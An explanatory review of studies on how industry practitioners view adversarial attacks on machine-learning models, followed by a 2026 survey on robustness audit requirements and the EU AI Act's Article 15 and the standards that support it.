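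For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people from European companies with fewer than 200 employees to study how practitioners picture attacks. Two large multinationals refused to take part after assessing the risks. Each participant drew the steps of a machine-learning project and marked where an attacker might strike. The researchers then described some attacks, which participants could add to the drawing. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says they were remote because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the year is probably wrong.

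Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security. One participant in healthcare said an attacker attempting evasion would need to know which keys the company used, but someone who can submit an input to a model can attempt evasion without breaking into the company's computers. Seven of the 15 participants doubted that anyone had the motive or ability to attack their models.

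Thirteen participants mentioned ordinary security defences, such as passwords and encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that would make attacks on a model harder, but they had often introduced it for another reason. For example, three had people checking the data or results, but not as a defence.

The drawings also showed a difference from academic research, which usually studies one model in isolation. Eleven participants described their project as a sequence of steps, and six mentioned several models or several such sequences. Testing one model may therefore give a misleading picture of the product, since a later step could catch that model's error or pass it on to another model.

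### Attacks that practitioners had seen

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people with an anonymous questionnaire. They recruited unpaid volunteers through personal contacts and online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the sample may overrepresent people interested in attacks. The sample also included 35 academics without industry experience, who were less likely to have seen an attack on a deployed product.

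Twenty-four respondents (17%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. But when the researchers asked for details, only five described attacks on a model. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as hijacked computing power, and nine gave too little information to classify.

Three of the five attacks were evasion and two were poisoning. In one evasion case, job applicants flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two involved image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one poisoning case, workers who felt threatened by automation delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The description of the other poisoning case was vague. That leaves three apparently deliberate attacks among 139 people,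 or about 2%. Another respondent, answering a different question, described users who tried out comments to learn how to get past a spam filter.

The vehicle errors show how hard it can be to distinguish an attack from an accident, since a camera may make the same mistake on a dirty sign as on one someone has altered. The distinction matters to a safety engineer because it affects how often the error is likely to recur, but the car needs to respond safely in either case.

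Before naming any attacks, the researchers asked respondents about their most pressing security challenges. Respondents mentioned evasion three times, poisoning seven times, and ordinary security problems 35 times. Later, half of the respondents rated their risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high.

### What stops teams from testing with attacks

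In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated the reasons for this lack of attention. They interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers, mostly recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork, and paid them $89 each. The job advertisement did not mention security, which reduced the risk that only people interested in attacks would apply. However, freelancers may have less influence over a company's priorities than permanent staff, and may know less about its security team's work.

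Mink and colleagues mainly asked participants about barriers to defending machine learning against attacks. Nearly half of the participants had not heard of such attacks, and only one had ever put a defence in place. The study sorted the barriers into three groups: learning about attacks, assessing the risk, and putting defences in place. Each group also helps explain why few teams run attack-based robustness tests.

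**Learning about attacks.** Several participants thought that security had nothing to do with their work on models. Company training covered passwords and fraudulent emails, and no participant had come across attacks on models in an online course. Three had encountered the subject at university, but none of the three could describe a specific defence for the data or the model. Others had heard about attacks by chance, from podcasts or social media. Research papers were hard to understand and often did not explain how to apply the results.

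Only one participant had tested a model's vulnerability to attacks, and none monitored a deployed model for them. Others measured accuracy or tried unusual inputs by hand. One offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model. Mink and colleagues thought tests with unusual inputs were unlikely to find the weaknesses that a gradient-based attack would reveal.

Misunderstandings also led participants to underestimate the risk. One, whose company let clients send data to its models over the internet, thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. But black-box evasion requires only the access that clients already have. Another trusted their company's security team to stop attacks before they reached the model. That team might stop an intruder but miss a client who submits a misleading input, because clients are allowed to send data to the model.

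Participants often did not know who was responsible for protecting a model. Data scientists expected the security team to do it, but several had no contact with that team. Deadlines and costs were further obstacles to putting defences in place. A defence contractor, the only participant whose work explicitly included attacks, said a company would need "three or four very expensive individuals" to do the job properly.

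Some defences also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. One participant thought customers would accept this if an attack could ruin the whole project, but another said a bank would not, because errors cost it money. A team that can't accept this loss of accuracy may see little point in testing its model against attacks, although the results could still help it decide where to use the model or whether to add another sensor.

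None of the participants knew of ready-made defences, and several wanted them in the software they already used. Kumar and colleagues had already listed three available testing tools in 2020, including the free Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Most of the practitioners in Cannavale and colleagues' later survey had still not heard of the toolbox, so its availability evidently wasn't enough to make testing common.

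### How much access attackers have

A team testing its model must also decide how much its simulated attacker knows. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined whether researchers' assumptions about attackers' knowledge match real systems. They surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, asking who could access the data, the model and its outputs. They excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

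The difference is clearest for evasion attacks. Many researchers assume a white-box attacker, who can see the model's weights and submit inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents, about 11 people, said outsiders could do both, while 34.6% said outsiders could at least submit inputs.

Black-box attackers usually learn about a model by submitting many inputs (queries) and studying the outputs. Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that attacks needed in 11 research papers with the number that respondents' systems allowed.

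| Queries | Attacks needing this number, of 11 papers | Systems allowing this number, share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | Not applicable | 15.6% |
| No answer | Not applicable | 19.1% |

Eight of the 11 attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of the systems allowed a number in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much access. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because a system that allows unlimited queries also allows 1,000. When the higher categories are included, an attack with 1,000 queries would be possible on at least 24% of the systems, and one with just over 100 on up to 29%. Most of the systems therefore still don't allow the access that these attacks assume.

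These percentages measure access, not the share of models that an attacker could fool. Grosse and colleagues describe 4.1% of the models as "vulnerable" to white-box evasion but did not attack any of them. The lowest option in the printed questionnaire is fewer than ten queries, so the 36.5% may include systems that allow a few queries. The researchers also give a margin of error of about 6%, although their sample was not random.

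Cars don't fit these categories easily. A carmaker may keep its perception network secret and truthfully answer that outsiders can't query it. But anyone can place an object in front of the camera, and an attacker who buys the car can test it as often as they like. That buyer might not count as an outsider, because the survey grouped clients with employees.

An attacker who can't see a network's outputs can attempt a transfer attack, which means preparing an attack on a similar network and then using it on the target. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents said that outsiders could submit inputs but not see outputs, and Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on this situation. Someone who attacks a car from the roadside without owning it is in a similar position.

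### Whether low concern is a mistake

Practitioners may worry little about attacks because they don't understand the risk, and the interviews provide good evidence that many lack the relevant knowledge. Some of the security analysts in Kumar and colleagues' study assumed that developers had already tested popular machine-learning libraries against attacks. In Mink and colleagues' study, the employee of the company with the online models had not recognised one way the company was exposed. Mink and colleagues also cite real attacks, including one in which criminals deceived a payment company's facial recognition to impersonate victims.

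In the survey of 139 people, respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were significantly more concerned about each of them. This fits the idea that ignorance causes low concern, but as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, people who already worry about attacks may also read more about them.

The low number of reported attacks is also weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target 10% of companies in a year, but only one in five of those companies notices. Then 2% of companies would report an attack, the same share as if attackers had targeted 2% and every targeted company had noticed. None of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored their models for attacks, which means many attacks could go unnoticed. Companies that notice an attack may not report it in a useful form. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*,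 note that there are still no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents.

The alternative explanation is that practitioners are right that attackers have easier ways in. A thief who can guess a password, for instance, doesn't need an adversarial example. Apruzzese and colleagues summed up this view in the title of a paper cited by Grosse's group, writing that real attackers "don't compute gradients". One cybersecurity specialist interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for fraud, but without any systematic scientific method.

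Incident data also support this explanation. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compiled a database of 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. The database includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, and a subtle evasion attack is probably harder to notice than a data breach.

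Many respondents to the 2022 survey also gave specific reasons for considering evasion irrelevant. Eleven said an attacker couldn't reach the necessary data, ten said the attack didn't apply to their use of the model, and seven doubted that anyone would bother. These are sensible points to raise in a threat model, but five replies referred to training data, which an evasion attack doesn't alter, so some respondents had apparently misunderstood the attack.

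The survey of 271 people suggests that low concern about attacks can be justified even when it doesn't result from careful judgement. Access to most of the systems was limited, which Grosse and colleagues suggest may explain the low concern in earlier studies. However, they found no significant relationship between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had to their models. Many companies may have kept their models private for business reasons and gained some protection by accident. If such a company later offers its model online, its staff may not realise that it has lost that protection.

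Even a well-informed team could reasonably decide against a defence. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians normally and all of them under attack, and a defence cuts misses under attack to 20% but raises normal misses to 3%. The defence reduces total misses only if attackers interfere with more than about 2.4% of encounters. That seems very unlikely on a public road, so the defence would probably cause more accidents than it prevented.

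This reasoning doesn't apply to testing, because an attack-based test leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Such tests can also be useful when there is no attacker, because a search for the worst case can reveal weaknesses that random tests miss, as in the invented example of the classifier with the ageing sensor. Mink and colleagues' criticism of tests with unusual inputs is similar, although they were concerned with deliberate attacks.

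That argument is convincing only if the weakness could matter in use. An attack may use a combination of pixel changes that no sensor fault or weather would produce. A team that fixes every such weakness might have too little time left to deal with fog and worn lenses. After an attack succeeds, engineers should therefore ask whether anything in the operational design domain could cause a similar change.

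How far either explanation applies to safety-critical products is uncertain, because the five studies report respondents' industries, not whether their products could injure people.

| Study | Sample | Closest figures for safety-critical work |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | 5 in healthcare |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people | 3 in healthcare, all at one company |
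| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 people | 12.9% in healthcare |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 people | No share given; jobs included military data analysis, radar and detecting faulty car parts |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 271 people | 15.5% in healthcare, 9.2% in the automotive industry |

The last survey therefore had about 42 respondents in healthcare and 25 in the automotive industry. The published access figures aren't broken down by industry, so they don't show whether car makers' models are harder to access than others.

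### Two small studies from 2026

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) present two newer studies, one of professionals and one of students. For the first, they surveyed 12 people with experience in security, privacy or machine learning, recruited through a university alumni network and a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity.

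Five of the 12 participants had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoning best described how someone might attack one, and two chose altered inputs. Most of the 12 expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. This resembles the concern about accuracy in Mink and colleagues' interviews.

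The researchers also compared participants' backgrounds with their concern about attacks. They conclude that a background in security is associated with greater concern, but a background in machine learning is not. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The p-value, which is the probability of an association at least this strong arising by chance, was 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.056 and 0.101 for machine learning. With only 12 participants, one different answer could move 0.056 below the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers also ran six such tests, and a common correction for multiple tests lowers the limit to about 0.008. Only one result, for a background in privacy, meets that limit.

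In the second study, 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two "capture the flag" exercises, in which participants solve a security puzzle to reveal a hidden code. One showed how a model learns from what users type, and the other showed how a shop's chatbot can be poisoned. Afterwards, more students agreed that such exercises are a good way to learn about machine learning, and more recognised its connection with security. All the students were volunteers who were enthusiastic about security or capture-the-flag competitions, and the study had no comparison group.

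Kakkad and colleagues can't establish how industry and academia differ, because the two groups mostly answered different questions. Neither study measured whether teams now run more attack-based tests. The exercises do address one barrier reported in the 2023 interviews, the lack of practical teaching material. Fourteen of the 15 students had taken part in such competitions, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning from them. The researchers asked students for their opinions of the exercises but did not test whether the students could then find a weakness in another model.

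## A 2026 survey on what a robustness audit should require

A team that has tested its model against attacks, fog or unfamiliar data may still have to convince a customer or regulator that the results are good enough. An audit is a structured way to check whether they are. For *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues compiled 43 requirements for such audits and asked 128 people to rate them. In the European Union, the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be robust, but it does not specify how robust.

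### What an audit adds to a test

A test produces a result, such as the share of noisy images that a network classifies correctly, while an audit assesses whether the available evidence supports a specific claim. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim by the object it covers, how that object should behave, the conditions under which it should do so, and what result is acceptable. The table applies this definition to an invented network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays.

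| Part of the claim | Example | Problem an auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 2.1 of the network, with its image-processing software | The team tested version 2.0 |
| Behaviour | Detects collapsed lungs | The test accepted a report of any abnormality |
| Conditions | X-rays from scanners A and B | Most test images came from scanner A |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 90% detected on each scanner, shown with 95% confidence | The report combines the two scanners |

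Suppose that, according to the test report, the network found 194 of 200 collapsed lungs. With 95% confidence, its detection rate is then at least about 94%. But the auditor discovers that the network found 149 of 150 on scanner A and only 45 of 50 on scanner B. At the same confidence level, the results for scanner B support a rate of only at least about 80%. The evidence therefore supports the claim for scanner A but not for scanner B, even though nobody made a mistake in running the test.

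A network can also pass an audit based on a badly chosen claim. The claim here sets no limit on false alarms, so a network that reported a collapsed lung in every X-ray would satisfy it. One of the 43 requirements is to involve experts while the team is still choosing its acceptance criteria, and a radiologist would probably notice that the limit was missing.

Auditors' access determines what they can find. Besides black-box and white-box access, Owotogbe and colleagues describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, data and internal test results. In the example, an auditor would need those internal records to discover that the team had tested the wrong version or combined the scanners.

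### From 74 papers to 43 requirements

Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records of research published between January 2019 and February 2026 and kept 74 papers. Their database searches required words such as "practitioner" or "engineer" together with "interview" or "survey". They acknowledge that this requirement may have excluded technical work on robustness, a notable gap in a list meant to guide technical assessments.

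Of the 43 requirements, 22 concern the audit's activities and evidence, such as checking test data for errors. Another 16 concern people and organisations, such as who decides whether a system with an unsolved problem may stay in use. The other five concern qualities of the audit itself, such as its cost. All of them are general. For example, one requires the data to "sufficiently cover" the relevant groups and operating conditions, but the auditor has to decide how much data is sufficient, as the engineers of perception systems did when they wrote their requirements.

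The survey ran from 8 July to 15 August 2026. The researchers invited 1,720 people they found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 responded. The researchers excluded 15 respondents whose answers were inconsistent, meaningless or apparently random. The remaining 128 rated every requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Overall, 81.20% of the 5,504 ratings were a 4 or 5, 12.88% were neutral and 5.92% were a 1 or 2. The sample is smaller than the number of ratings may suggest, because 128 people each rated 43 requirements. The table shows the highest and lowest results and some others of interest.

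| Requirement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure compatibility with existing infrastructure | 88.28% | 7.81% | 3.91% |
| Check the quality of the data | 87.50% | 7.81% | 4.69% |
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.72% | 7.03% | 6.25% |
| Use standardised metrics | 82.81% | 6.25% | 10.94% |
| Monitor deployed systems | 81.25% | 13.28% | 5.47% |
| Include independent review | 75.78% | 20.31% | 3.91% |
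| Apply training-time mitigations | 73.44% | 21.09% | 5.47% |
| Prioritise stakeholders by risk | 71.88% | 19.53% | 8.59% |

The infrastructure requirement is that audit tools should work with the system's interfaces, data formats and computing resources. Its high rating is consistent with the complaints about poorly fitting tools in Cannavale and colleagues' survey. But hardly anyone would argue for incompatible tools, and only two more people agreed with this requirement than with the one about documentation.

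Risk-based stakeholder involvement means deciding whom to involve, and how much, based partly on how badly a failure could affect them. It was the least popular requirement, but 92 of the 128 respondents supported it.

The low rating for training-time mitigation, such as adversarial training, may result from how the requirement was worded. In the table of survey results, the requirement is to apply such methods, whereas in the final list the auditor should assess whether they work. An auditor who helped to train a model would no longer be independent, and one respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering". The rating is therefore poor evidence that respondents doubted the training methods themselves.

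Owotogbe and colleagues classified 41 of the requirements as "strongly supported", meaning that they had a median rating of at least 4 and that at least 75% of respondents agreed with them. The researchers chose these thresholds themselves. Independent review needed 96 people to agree and 97 did, so it would have fallen into the lower category if two of them had answered differently.

The survey also can't show which requirements an auditor should drop if there isn't time for all of them, because respondents rated each requirement separately and could endorse every one. Asking respondents to choose the ten most important requirements would have been more useful to a company with two weeks for an audit.

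### Comments on access, risk and suppliers

Respondents also wrote 586 comments that the researchers considered substantive. Most led the researchers to change a requirement's wording or scope, and none led them to remove one.

Several respondents wanted the requirements to account for how much access an auditor has. One described "unclear access scope" as a practical barrier, and another wanted auditors to state explicitly what an audit leaves out. The final list requires an audit policy to specify what auditors can inspect and how any restrictions limit their conclusions. An auditor with only black-box access to the X-ray network could report its detection rate on the auditor's own images, but couldn't confirm how the manufacturer obtained its figure.

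Others wanted the amount of work to depend on the risk. One cautioned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and another proposed different requirements for different levels of risk. Respondents also objected to repeating an audit after every minor change. They preferred scheduled reviews, with extra ones after incidents or important changes. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which changes are important. A team that looks only at average accuracy could wrongly treat a retrained network as a minor update.

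Two respondents pointed out a gap concerning outside suppliers. A product may depend on another company's model, data or cloud service, which the auditor often can't examine and the supplier can change. In response, the researchers added a 44th requirement that auditors identify these dependencies, assess how a failure or change could affect the system, and state how limited access restricts their conclusions. They suggest using a bill of materials, which lists the software, models and datasets in a product. This would help an auditor identify a supplier's model but wouldn't show how robust the model is. The requirement was added after the survey, so nobody has rated it.

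Requirements for workflow integration, which means building robustness checks into development and operations, averaged 86.20% agreement, one of the highest scores of any category. In the comments, however, one respondent considered such integration "important but not foundational", and another questioned whether a valid audit should depend on it. A small hospital supplier could have good evidence about its network without an automated system for collecting it.

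### Who answered and what they had done

The researchers asked which robustness activities respondents had taken part in. The table shows four of the answers.

| Activity | Respondents, of 128 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing | 73 | 57% |
| Failure or error analysis | 71 | 55% |
| Robustness auditing or assessment | 42 | 33% |
| Robustness monitoring after deployment | 29 | 23% |

About two-thirds of the sample therefore rated audit requirements without reporting any experience auditing or assessing robustness. The figure for testing is probably higher than among developers in general, because the researchers searched GitHub for projects about robustness.

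A total of 104 people (81.25%) agreed with the requirement to monitor deployed systems, but only 29 had done such monitoring, so at least 75 endorsed a practice they hadn't taken part in. They aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a developer may never have had a deployed system to monitor, or may work at a company where another team does it. But the share who agreed with the requirement can't be used to estimate how many companies meet it.

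Respondents were also mostly young and fairly new to the subject. Fifty-seven per cent were aged 18 to 24. Forty per cent had less than a year of experience in robustness assessment or auditing, and another 41% had one to three years. Owotogbe and colleagues counted academic as well as professional experience, so some respondents may have been students. Only 22 of the 128 respondents were in Europe. The background questions didn't cover whether respondents' products could injure people, so the results for safety-critical work can't be separated from the rest.

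Inexperience could raise or lower the ratings. Someone who has never paid for an audit may underestimate its cost and agree too readily, but may also tick "neutral" on an unfamiliar topic. The researchers didn't test for differences between groups, but they published the data, so others could check whether experienced auditors were more critical.

Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They write that the sample is not statistically representative and includes people who are not experienced auditors. They also note that volunteers may differ from non-volunteers, that rating 43 requirements can be tiring, and that respondents may favour anything that sounds like good governance. These effects could be large. If 60% of respondents agreed with every requirement and the other 40% agreed with half of them, overall agreement would be 80%, close to the actual result.

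The researchers also recognise that agreement doesn't show that a requirement is feasible, that respondents understood it in the same way, or that following it improves an audit. They recommend trying the requirements in real audits and having several auditors assess the same system, which would provide much better evidence. If three auditors examined the X-ray network and only one noticed the problem with scanner B, the requirements would need more detail, however many people had endorsed them.

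The research received funding from Deloitte, which sells auditing and consulting services and could benefit from demand for such audits. According to the paper, Deloitte had no role in the study's design, analysis or publication.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act demands

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life cycle. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses. Providers must also declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the text.

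The part on robustness requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. This includes the problems that corruption robustness covers, such as worn sensors and bad weather, as well as problems outside the model, such as a failed component. The measures a provider uses can include backup and fail-safe plans, so a safety cage could help meet the requirement. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must also limit the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs.

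The article treats adversarial robustness as a matter of cybersecurity. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against altered inputs and poisoned training data.

Article 15 doesn't specify an error rate, a list of disturbances or a compulsory test. Its wording also leaves unclear when a provider can stop improving a system. An "appropriate level" suggests a balance between risk and cost, whereas "as resilient as possible" could mean that a provider should add another safeguard whenever it can. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for appropriate risk mitigation, but regulators don't have to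 adopt them.

*Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. The manufacturer of the X-ray network could answer yes because it has a report, but an auditor would still have to discover that the report doesn't support the claim for scanner B.

### When the duties apply

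The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the law.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for listed uses (Annex III), such as some biometric systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
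| AI in products under EU product-safety law (Annex I), such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type of system, including units sold later. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of an X-ray system in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting Article 15, though it must still comply with medical device law. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

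The regulation's explanation of this exemption doesn't mention retraining. A manufacturer that retrains its network on new images may therefore have to argue about whether this significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid updating an old network, even when new data could make it more robust.

Several safety-critical industries come under separate rules. The regulation removes machinery from the group to which Article 15 applies directly and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components. The AI Act amended the approval laws for cars in a similar way, so Article 15 will affect most of the automotive engineers in the earlier studies only indirectly, through later rules for vehicles.

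Once the duties apply, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Owotogbe and colleagues.

### How far standards say what is enough

The AI Act relies on technical standards for much of the missing detail. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on robustness and several other subjects. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

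The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, the comment period on a 2025 version closed on 6 January 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a 2026 version on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, as a draft dated January 2027, so the final standard will probably come later than that.

The Serbian institute describes the document's requirements as high-level and horizontal, meaning they apply across industries. A document that covers both medical scans and examination marking is unlikely to specify a detection rate for collapsed lungs. It could require providers to set a threshold in advance, as ISO/IEC's draft on neural networks does, but that wouldn't establish whether 90% is enough.

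A separate draft standard on cybersecurity may come closer to defining how much protection against attacks is enough. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* describes objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a related standard, EN 18286 on quality management for the AI Act, as published in 2026. A quality-management standard concerns how a company organises its work, so it can't determine how well a particular network should perform in poor conditions.

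To speed up the work, the standards bodies can skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation has a positive result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They must then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. If the robustness standard follows this route, an objection that its criteria are too vague might not change the first edition.

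The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 15 and the neighbouring requirements, and these could include worked examples for particular products. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that standards specify what a robustness claim must contain and the minimum evidence it needs, but let methods and thresholds vary by industry. Under such a standard, the manufacturer of the X-ray network would have to name both scanners and report their results separately. Radiologists and medical regulators would still have to decide how many missed collapsed lungs are acceptable.
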